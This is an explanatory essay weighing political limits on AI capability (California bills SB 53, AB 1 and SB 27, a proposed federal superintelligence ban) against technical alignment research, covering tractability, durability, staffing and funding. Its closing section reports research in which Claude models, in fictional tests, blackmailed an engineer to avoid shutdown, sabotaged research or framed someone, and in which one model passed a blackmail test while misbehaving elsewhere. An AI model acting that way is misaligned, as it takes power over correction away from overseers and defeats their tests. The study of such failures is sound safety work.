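# Political limits on AI compared with technical alignment: which is more tractable, and what wins lasting support for limits

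## What is being compared

Technical alignment and AI governance are two ways of reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and company rules for building and using AI. The two overlap, since a law can require a company to do alignment work and a regulator needs technical tests to judge whether a system is safe. But they draw on different skills and institutions, and anyone with a career or a budget to devote to AI risk has to decide how to divide it between them.

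Some people think that getting governments to limit how powerful AI becomes is more achievable than making it safe by technical means. The forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* takes this view ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good). Others reply that such limits are hard to win, harder to keep and of little use without technical progress. Who is right depends largely on what "limit" and "achievable" mean.

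### Alignment and governance in practice

The most familiar alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company takes a language model that has learned to predict text, generates several answers to the same request, and pays people to pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences so that it can score new answers, and the company trains the first model to produce answers that score highly. Because raters choose what looks right to them, training can favour persuasive or flattering answers over correct ones. This could become dangerous when a system knows more than its raters.

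Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, defines a solution in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* as avoiding a loss of control over superintelligent AI and getting access to its main benefits. Superintelligent AI would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so making a chatbot polite and useful falls far short of solving the problem.

One example of governance is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, lists its main provisions. The largest AI companies must publish their safety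 and security protocols and report their most critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who blow the whistle. None of these provisions changes how a model works or stops a company from building one.

In a later essay of the same series, Carlsmith says safe development depends on three things: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Alignment research belongs under safety progress. SB 53 mostly helps outsiders with risk evaluation. The dispute is about capability restraint, so the comparison is mainly between alignment and one part of governance.

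### From disclosure to a ban

A capability limit, or cap, is a rule that restricts how powerful AI systems may become, or how fast, rather than how people use them. Most AI laws set no such limit. The measures put forward in the United States by December 2026 ranged from requirements to publish documents to a permanent ban. Several were put forward on 7 December, when California's legislature opened its new session.

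Disclosure is the mildest political limit on AI. California's SB 53 is a disclosure law, but an earlier version also required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the audits among the provisions that legislators removed to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The audit requirement met this resistance even though it was years from taking effect and the same committee had passed the earlier version by ten votes to none.

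Testing and audits came back in Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally, and would have state-assigned evaluators oversee large developers. Mowshowitz's blog post *RTFB* (2026) describes it as a tougher SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement".

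Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Such a power limits capability only if it covers training, because a company barred only from releasing a model could still train a stronger one and use it internally. Even a power to stop training works only case by case, after something has gone wrong or appears about to. AB 1 is best classed as a conditional limit, since it sets no standing ceiling but would allow the office to impose one.

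Caps on compute or research speed are capability limits in the full sense. Senator Josh Becker's Senate Bill 27 (SB 27) has two, both starting on 1 April 2027, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain how they would work. (They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.)

- The research compute cap would let a company spend no more than a fixed percentage of its computing power on frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.
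- The deployment lag would impose a waiting period after the last change to a model. During it the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or run it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The length is also blank.

The lag is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Making each model wait before it can help build the next slows this process. The compute cap instead limits the volume of research. If the cap were 50 percent, a company with a million chips could use half a million for research, and buying another million would double that allowance. A percentage cap therefore slows progress without setting a maximum level of capability. This is what people mean by pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth without stopping it. The San Francisco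 Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the emergency services office set further limits on research if it found progress accelerating at a pace that threatened security or developers' control of their systems.

SB 27 applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations that make up a training run). This compute threshold helps determine who must comply, but it doesn't cap the size of future models. A company above it may still train a model with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

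A pause halts the building of more capable systems, for a set time or until conditions are met. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill for one in the same week. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. On that description, it would stop one route to more capable systems but not all frontier development.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a federal bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It is the strongest measure in the range because it has no end date. This ordering is only rough, since a ban on superintelligence alone might constrain a company less next year than SB 27 would. Such a ban would do little to limit how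 fast companies move towards superintelligence.

Evidence about one of these measures transfers poorly to the others. A poll in which most people favour safety testing is weak evidence about support for a pause, and a legislature that passes a disclosure law may refuse to pass a compute cap. The Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can back without seeming extreme, also shifts. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, thinks it would have been well outside that window a year earlier.

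The same cap can also have very different results depending on whether a state, a country or a group of countries adopts it. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though "fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense", and regards international restraint as the hard case. A national cap leaves developers abroad free to continue, which weakens the cap and gives its opponents an argument.

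### What "more tractable" means

In ordinary speech a tractable problem is a manageable one. Effective altruists use the word more narrowly, as one term in a framework for deciding which problems should get more money and people. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at the grant-making project GiveWell Labs, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement. It breaks the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

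good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The factors are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fuller account. It calls tractability "solvability" and measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve.

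An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose alignment receives $100 million a year, campaigning for limits receives $10 million, and solving either problem would do equal good. Suppose also that each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the alignment problem but only 0.05% of the political one, which makes alignment twice as tractable. An extra $1 million would raise alignment spending by 1% and solve 0.1% of that problem. Given to campaigning instead, it would raise spending by 10% and solve 0.5% of the political problem. The return is five times higher on the less tractable problem because that problem receives only a tenth as much funding.

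The claim that politics is "more tractable" is about how much a further increase in effort would achieve, given the effort already being made. It doesn't predict that governments will cap AI before researchers align it. More work can make a lot of progress on a problem that has almost no hope of being fully solved, while sometimes no amount of money seems to solve what remains of a mostly solved one. In casual argument, people usually mean what the next dollar or recruit would achieve, which is tractability multiplied by neglectedness.

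80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort solves roughly the same additional share of a problem. On similar assumptions, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that calling one cause a hundred times more tractable than another is a very strong claim. For it to be true, the first cause must be unusually tractable, returns must depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or the second cause must have no feasible plan of attack. Someone who thinks present methods cannot align a superintelligence at all is in effect claiming that alignment has no such plan, which is a technical judgement that political evidence cannot settle.

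The framework doesn't fit either side of this comparison well. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that it can mislead when nobody knows how hard a problem is, and gives open questions in alignment and the enactment of policy as possible examples. A bill that falls one vote short limits nothing, however much its supporters spent. 80,000 Hours deals with this by counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction, but the answer then depends on somebody's guess at the 10%. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations) adds that doubling investment may solve almost nothing when only a small part of a problem can be worked on today. This may limit progress on both sides, since researchers cannot yet experiment on a superintelligence and campaigners in California cannot pass laws for China.

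How the problem is defined matters more than any of this. 80,000 Hours cautions that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could exploit this. For example, "pass SB 27" will look more tractable than "make superintelligence safe". A fair comparison measures both approaches against the same problem, such as the risk that humanity loses control of advanced AI. A signed bill then counts only for how much it reduces that risk. A cap would do so mostly through delay. The value of a year's delay depends on what people do with the year, including the alignment research they finish, so an estimate for political limits has to include one for technical alignment.

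### Agreement, salience and durability

A capability limit won't remove much risk unless people agree with it, they care enough about it to act, and it lasts. Evidence that a limit meets one of these conditions is often mistaken for evidence about the others.

A person can tell a pollster that AI should slow down and never think of it again. A legislator therefore has reason to care less about agreement than about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, donate or contact a politician. If a cap is popular but few voters would punish legislators for its defeat, while a handful of companies would spend heavily to defeat it, the legislator's safest course is to let it fail. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. That will requires both agreement and salience, and Carlsmith expects it could change quickly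 as evidence of danger builds up and AI affects more people's lives.

Buy-in means that both the public and the groups able to block or undo a rule accept it, so public feeling is only part of it. Organised opposition, not a popular outcry against auditing, led to the removal of the audits from SB 53.

A rule is durable if it keeps its full force through changes of government, lobbying and technical change. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because many actors could develop AI unsafely, new leaders might withdraw their country from an agreement, and inspectors would struggle to verify limits on algorithmic research. State laws face a more immediate risk of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would pre-empt state rules on AI model development for three years. The draft could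 conflict with parts of the Californian bills before they have had any effect.

Once in force, a law can also change its own prospects by creating supporters who strengthen it or opponents who undo it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Carlsmith worries that a badly designed limit could produce backlash and polarisation without making anyone safer. A lapsed cap could also release an "overhang" of unused progress into society all at once.

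Not every limit needs to be permanent, though. Carlsmith thinks even temporary success could make a significant difference. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that SB 27 might gain a year or so, and they want to use part of that year to win something more durable at the federal and international levels.

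## The argument that politics is the easier route, and the replies

### From alignment research to calls for a ban

In the 2000s and 2010s, people who feared losing control of AI mostly tried to prevent it through research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was one of the first to try this, but it later stopped treating research as its main hope. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It worked on theoretical foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. By December 2020 its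 leaders had concluded that the newer programme had "largely failed".

Few people in the field argued for slowing AI down in those years. In a passage quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Yudkowsky predicted that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. Katja Grace, who writes for the research site AI Impacts, thought her colleagues had a double standard, because they met huge technical obstacles with huge efforts but treated political obstacles as a reason to stop thinking. As she tells it, with some comic exaggeration, they spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, found it hard, and then dismissed the idea of persuading people not to build dangerous machines as too ambitious. She did not claim that slowing AI would be easy, and she could "go either way" on whether near-term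 attempts were a good idea.

MIRI changed course in 2023 because GPT-4 was more capable than some of its staff had expected, which left less time for a technical solution, and because politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than they had expected. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy change were now its top priority, and described its new hope for international agreements as relative. Bourgon says more bluntly that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. Someone could accept this comparison while thinking that politics is nearly hopeless.

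By May 2024, MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's article of the same name, Yudkowsky regards everything short of a total ban as meaningless, including safety evaluations and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. Carlsmith notes, however, that Yudkowsky has supported interpretability research elsewhere. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and security, judged the book's central thesis unproven.

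Anyone who accepts that thesis has nearly enough reason to prefer politics to research. But many people who favour limits think catastrophe is only a serious possibility, so they need other reasons.

### Familiar tools for an unfamiliar job

One reason is that alignment requires discoveries, which can't be scheduled. Bourgon wrote that humanity's technical understanding was vastly below what aligning a smarter-than-human system would probably require. Limits, by contrast, require laws, inspectors and treaties, which governments already know how to produce. Carlsmith mentions the safety rules for aircraft and nuclear power, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Frontier AI also needs advanced chips, whose supply chain depends on a handful of companies, and this gives governments something physical to control.

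Governments may not need to understand AI well to slow it down. Grace observes that poorly informed regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it run well.

She is right about a blunt halt, but many advocates want more than that. They want dangerous development to stop until it is safe, while safety research and harmless products continue. Somebody then has to judge what is safe, and that judgement depends on the science that the political route was supposed to do without. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training, but expects contested decisions because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

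The job gets harder between rival countries. Carlsmith imagines an American developer submitting its evidence of safety to an international body. The evidence might contain the developer's most valuable secrets, and some of the body's staff might secretly be working for China. Carlsmith offers only tentative solutions.

Political limits must also be in place before dangerous systems arrive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If dangerous systems are five years away, a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate would come too late, as would a proof that takes fifteen years to find.

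Political change can be sudden, though. Grace recalls that many people changed their minds in February 2020 as evidence about the pandemic accumulated. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies mobilising 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. These cases show how much people will do once they are frightened. But in both, the danger had already arrived, whereas a limit on superintelligence has to be in place beforehand.

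### Whether anyone would adopt the result

A method for aligning superintelligence does no good if the company that builds the superintelligence doesn't use it. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* warns independent researchers that a company may ignore their safeguards because using them takes time and effort, and blames the "race to the bottom" between competitors. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and nine adopt the method, the tenth can still cause a catastrophe. On this view, alignment research eventually needs political help, so people might as well start with politics.

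Limits have the same weakness, since the tenth company may be in a country that has not signed. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the threat would have no reason to cheat, because its own leaders would die too. They think people who expect cheating are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If a state pressed ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force against it.

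This answer makes nearly everything depend on persuasion. But if every developer and government were convinced that an unaligned superintelligence would kill them, alignment research would have little trouble with adoption either. Developers would use a working alignment method without a law requiring it, and would wait if no such method existed. The adoption problem is therefore a good reason to persuade people of the danger, if the danger is real, but a weaker reason to prefer laws to research.

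Research can also make safeguards easier to adopt. A company or legislature will more readily accept a safeguard that lowers a model's performance by 1% than one that halves it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practices spread through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and they also compete for staff. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This account comes from a chief executive whose company gains from a reputation for responsibility. The same essay also proposes legislation on testing, audits and the pace of development, so he doesn't rely on example alone.

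### Research that speeds up AI

Alignment research may bring the danger closer. The forum post argues that much of it is also capabilities research, and reports that Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, begged people to stop publishing interpretability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model better at doing what people ask. That is a step towards alignment, but it also makes the model a far more attractive product, which brings in revenue that pays for larger models.

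The post doesn't say how large this effect is. It must vary a lot between projects, since a better test for deception gives a company less to sell than a better way to make models follow instructions. If alignment and capabilities really are inseparable, that is a problem for supporters of limits too, because a rule that stopped capabilities research would also stop much of the alignment research it was meant to make time for.

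Political work can also do harm. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either. In surveys she cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%, so she doesn't see asking them to be cautious as an attack on them.

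### Who can do the work

The forum post also says that outsiders have less to contribute to alignment, because only the leading companies have access to the most advanced models. A citizen can write to a legislator without access to any model. This advantage of politics is only partial, because outsiders can study models whose developers publish the weights, and laws such as AB 1, with its state-assigned evaluators, could widen their access further.

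Political insiders have contacts and experience that an alignment researcher may lack. Bourgon says MIRI's charitable tax status somewhat limits its policy work. He also publishes a colleague's dissent from the whole change of strategy. The colleague thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. But the colleague most wanted research that would help regulators, such as work on safety standards.

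People who favour politics also say that it is neglected, which can make up for lower tractability. When Grace wrote in 2022, the people around her barely discussed slowing AI. By December 2026, senators had introduced bills to slow it and the head of a leading AI company was proposing a version of the idea, so anyone who still says politics is neglected needs new figures.

The usual measure of neglectedness also leaves out what opponents spend, because it counts only the resources going into a problem. Unlike work on a mathematical proof, a political campaign has opponents who spend money to defeat it. If campaigners double their budget and the companies respond by doubling theirs, the extra money may achieve very little.

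AI systems could also change the comparison by doing some of the work. Carlsmith thinks this is more promising for alignment, where human researchers are scarce and slow. Large amounts of AI labour may help less with political limits, which depend on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. But alignment has this advantage only if the AI systems doing the research are safe enough to trust, which is part of the problem they would be working on.

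### How a pause could backfire

Critics of a pause think it could leave the world in more danger, and point to three ways it might happen.

- **Worse alignment research.** Researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause they could test only the models they already had, which might not show the faults of stronger ones.
- **A sudden jump afterwards.** Chips would keep improving unless the pause covered them as well. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would be sixteen times greater after a ten-year pause. Developers could then train much stronger systems at once, with little time to find and fix problems along the way.
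- **Displacement.** Research would move underground or to countries with looser rules, where developers might take less care.

These objections don't apply equally to every limit. The deployment lag in SB 27, the Californian pacing bill, would let a company keep training and evaluating its newest model, so safety researchers would not be stuck with old ones. The worry about a sudden jump applies more to the bill's cap on research compute, because a company could keep buying chips, use most of them to serve customers, and switch them to research on the day the cap lapsed. Displacement is a problem for every national rule, and probably a bigger one the longer the rule lasts. Grace had already considered some arguments of this kind, including the idea that fast progress now makes later progress smoother. She thought most of them could go either way and knew of no decisive analysis.

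Carlsmith is more worried about concentrated power. A domestic regulator does not need to control the technology it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. No neutral authority exists to do the same job between countries, so restraint might mean merging AI development into one international project, or letting one country use military supremacy to enforce the rules. Either could lead to serious abuses of power, even if it made loss of control less likely. This objection applies much less to a state or national law.

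### What extra time is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can do all these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

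Amodei agrees with the critics that researchers need capable models to learn from, but thinks they now have them. The argument that researchers need more capable models could justify waiting every year, because next year's models will teach them even more. To avoid that conclusion, Amodei has to hold that today's models already show the failures that matter most. He also has a commercial interest, since the coordinated slowdown he describes would let leading developers keep their commercial advantage. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants only to slow it down.

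Grace gave a broader answer in 2022. Even if researchers learned nothing from the models during a delay, she argued, other safety and policy work would continue, relations between countries would change, and the public might change its mind and allow a longer delay. She also pointed out that a one-year delay gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful.

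Supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal.

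Lifland's group also modelled the deployment lag of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for much more capable models. They generously assumed that the lag began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the median case, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these estimates are very uncertain. A few measures of this size might together be worth having if Amodei is right that a year or two of delay would help a great deal, but they are only a beginning if Lifland is right.

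One company acting alone would probably gain even less. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead over its rivals to spend on alignment. This is an argument for a rule that binds all of these companies.

Yudkowsky and Soares want far longer, because they don't expect people of present-day intelligence to solve alignment. They would use the time to make humans smarter and let the enhanced humans do the research. On their book's website they suggest that eighty years "might well be enough". Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade to produce results and doubts that a ban could last that long. Pessimism about alignment therefore makes politics look better than research, but it also makes the politics harder, because the limit has to last longer.

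Carlsmith disagrees with people who would effectively give up technical work to focus entirely on restraint. Any restraint will probably be temporary, so someone has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe, including the AI systems that will do much of the later research. And if there is never any restraint, technical work may still improve humanity's chances. Carlsmith accepts that someone who is highly confident that only a multi-decade ban can save humanity has more reason to focus on the ban, but doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

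Delay also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might save some of them. Carlsmith adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, which superintelligence might also prevent. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks yearly reductions of that size would be quite easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

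The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less favourable to delay. In Carlsmith's summary, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that they would generally gain from a slowdown of a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99%, because the value of a delay depends on how fast the risk falls. If people use the delay for alignment research, the rate of that fall depends largely on how well the research goes.

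### Obstacles that nobody can see yet

Politics can look harder than technical alignment simply because more of its difficulties are known in advance. Campaigners can list most of the obstacles to a treaty before they start, such as rival governments, company money and the difficulty of inspection. Researchers have to do the research to find out why an untested method will fail.

This seems to have happened at MIRI. Bourgon writes that the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious that, until recently, MIRI had much more hope in alignment, despite little technical progress. The research programme that began in 2017 must have looked promising, and its leaders took about three years to conclude that it had largely failed.

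The bias can also make politics look easier than it is. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, it had about twenty years' experience of how alignment research fails and roughly one year of serious policy work. Politics has obstacles that a newcomer can miss, such as how opponents will react once a bill looks likely to pass.

### An illustrative calculation

Carlsmith suggests comparing the two routes by how far extra effort can move the probability of success, and what that success would be worth. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this involves. Let q be the chance that a limit holds, a1 the chance of a good outcome if it does, and a0 the chance of a good outcome if it doesn't. Then:

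chance of a good outcome = q × a1 + (1 − q) × a0

If a0 is 0.5, a1 is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. Political work that raises q by 0.05 increases the overall chance by 0.015, to 0.545. Technical work that raises both a0 and a1 by 0.05 increases it by 0.05, to 0.58. The table shows the same calculation for someone much more pessimistic about alignment, and a case in which technical work achieves only a fifth as much.

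| Illustrative values | Optimistic about alignment | Pessimistic about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome without a limit (a0) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Good outcome with a limit (a1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Chance that a limit holds (q) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overall chance of a good outcome | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| After raising q by 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.11 |
| After raising a0 and a1 by 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| After raising a0 and a1 by 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

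Technical work adds more to the total in both columns when it raises a1 and a0 each by as much as political work raises q. Adding 0.05 to both a1 and a0 always adds 0.05 to the total, because one of the two situations must occur. Adding 0.05 to q adds only 0.05 times the gap between a1 and a0, and that gap can't be more than 1.

Politics is the better choice in both columns when technical work raises the a's by only 0.01. So a low opinion of humanity's chances is not enough to favor politics. One also has to think that the same money or talent would move q over three times as much as it would move the a's in the optimistic column, and two and a half times as much in the pessimistic one. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether it would.

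The gap between a1 and a0 is what a limit is worth if it holds. Critics who say that a pause would backfire are claiming that the gap is small or even negative. If it is negative, the more a campaign raises q, the more harm it does.

Each kind of work can also change the value of the other. Suppose researchers in the optimistic case develop a method that is too slow to use in a race but works if there is time, raising a1 from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaving a0 unchanged. A rise of 0.05 in q then adds 0.02 to the overall chance of a good outcome, instead of 0.015. If they instead find a quick method that helps only when there is no limit, raising a0 from 0.5 to 0.6, the same rise in q adds only 0.01. Politics also affects the value of research. The slow method adds 0.01 to the overall chance when q is 0.1 and 0.05 when q is 0.5.

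In the model, a limit either holds or doesn't, and campaigning changes only q. Real campaigns can also change a0. A failed campaign would lower a0 if it turned AI developers against safety researchers, as Byrnes feared, but would raise it, even without a law, if it persuaded several companies to take more care.

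## Attempts to measure progress and effort on each side

Using the model above requires knowing how much an extra million dollars would change the chance that a limit holds, and how much it would change the chance of a good outcome with and without a limit. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so people have counted staff, grants and test results, and asked experts what they think.

### People

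*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By these estimates, technical staffing doubled in three years, while non-technical staffing grew fivefold.

If this is roughly right, it weakens the argument that politics is neglected. In 2022, one more person would have increased the non-technical workforce by 1% and the technical workforce by 0.33%. In 2025, the increases would have been 0.2% and 0.17%. If each doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem, as 80,000 Hours assumes, a newcomer now gains little by choosing non-technical work just because fewer people do it.

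The non-technical figure is probably too high, though. It relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an employee of one organisation, CFI, objects that the post credits it with 25 full-time equivalents, when perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of transformative AI and the rest is a broad range of ethics and humanities research. If the true non-technical total were half the estimate, the advantage of joining that side would be 2.4 to 1. Few of the people counted are probably campaigning for caps, since the category includes almost everything that isn't technical.

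The technical figure may be too low. Another reader noticed that the writer's estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 researchers to over 100 between the two editions, perhaps because each new count included people whom earlier counts had missed.

The size of the technical field depends heavily on what counts as safety work. *Reverse engineering*, a page from a review of technical research agendas, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on that branch of interpretability alone, which would be between a sixth and a third of the 600. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because it stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. Counting everyone who works on it would make the technical field several times larger, but excluding them makes the field appear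 to shrink whenever one of its ideas is widely adopted.

The companies appear to have few safety staff by any definition. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that, by her own rough estimate, the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Money

Grants are harder to count than people, because the largest funders don't publish all of them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders and gives the source of each figure in footnotes. For Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, it counts only public grants. Coefficient reportedly gave away about $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, and the bulletin does not establish how much of the unpublished part went to AI safety.

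Other figures are extrapolations or plans. Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The bulletin estimates about $354 million for 2026 by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. This estimate would be much too high if the rise came from a few large grants early in the year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million, according to a job advertisement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give $20–40 million.

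None of this shows how much money goes to each side. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF supported to sort them by cause, and assigned $34 million, or 86% of the money, to AI. Grants to an interpretability group and to a treaty campaign both count as AI. The philanthropic figures also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and on lobbying, so they miss much of the technical effort and nearly all of the political opposition to limits.

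Funding seems to have grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, but no one knows the ratio of funding between the two sides to within a factor of two.

### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Technical progress is easier to measure than effort, at least for failures that researchers can provoke on demand. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses one such failure, which Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Such tests are called honeypots because they give the model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. The researchers averaged results from three honeypots, which offered chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

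Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they used new transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

Another experiment used training material unlike the test: conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This worked as well as the best honeypot training with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

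In separate experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a further test, the benefits of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers do a lot of reinforcement learning after this training.

A model can score well on an alignment test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested for it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots. Someone who saw only the blackmail scores would have thought the problem solved in both models.

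This is progress on alignment because the training changed behaviour in situations it did not cover. But the experiments used small and medium-sized models that were several generations old by December 2026, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They write that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved.

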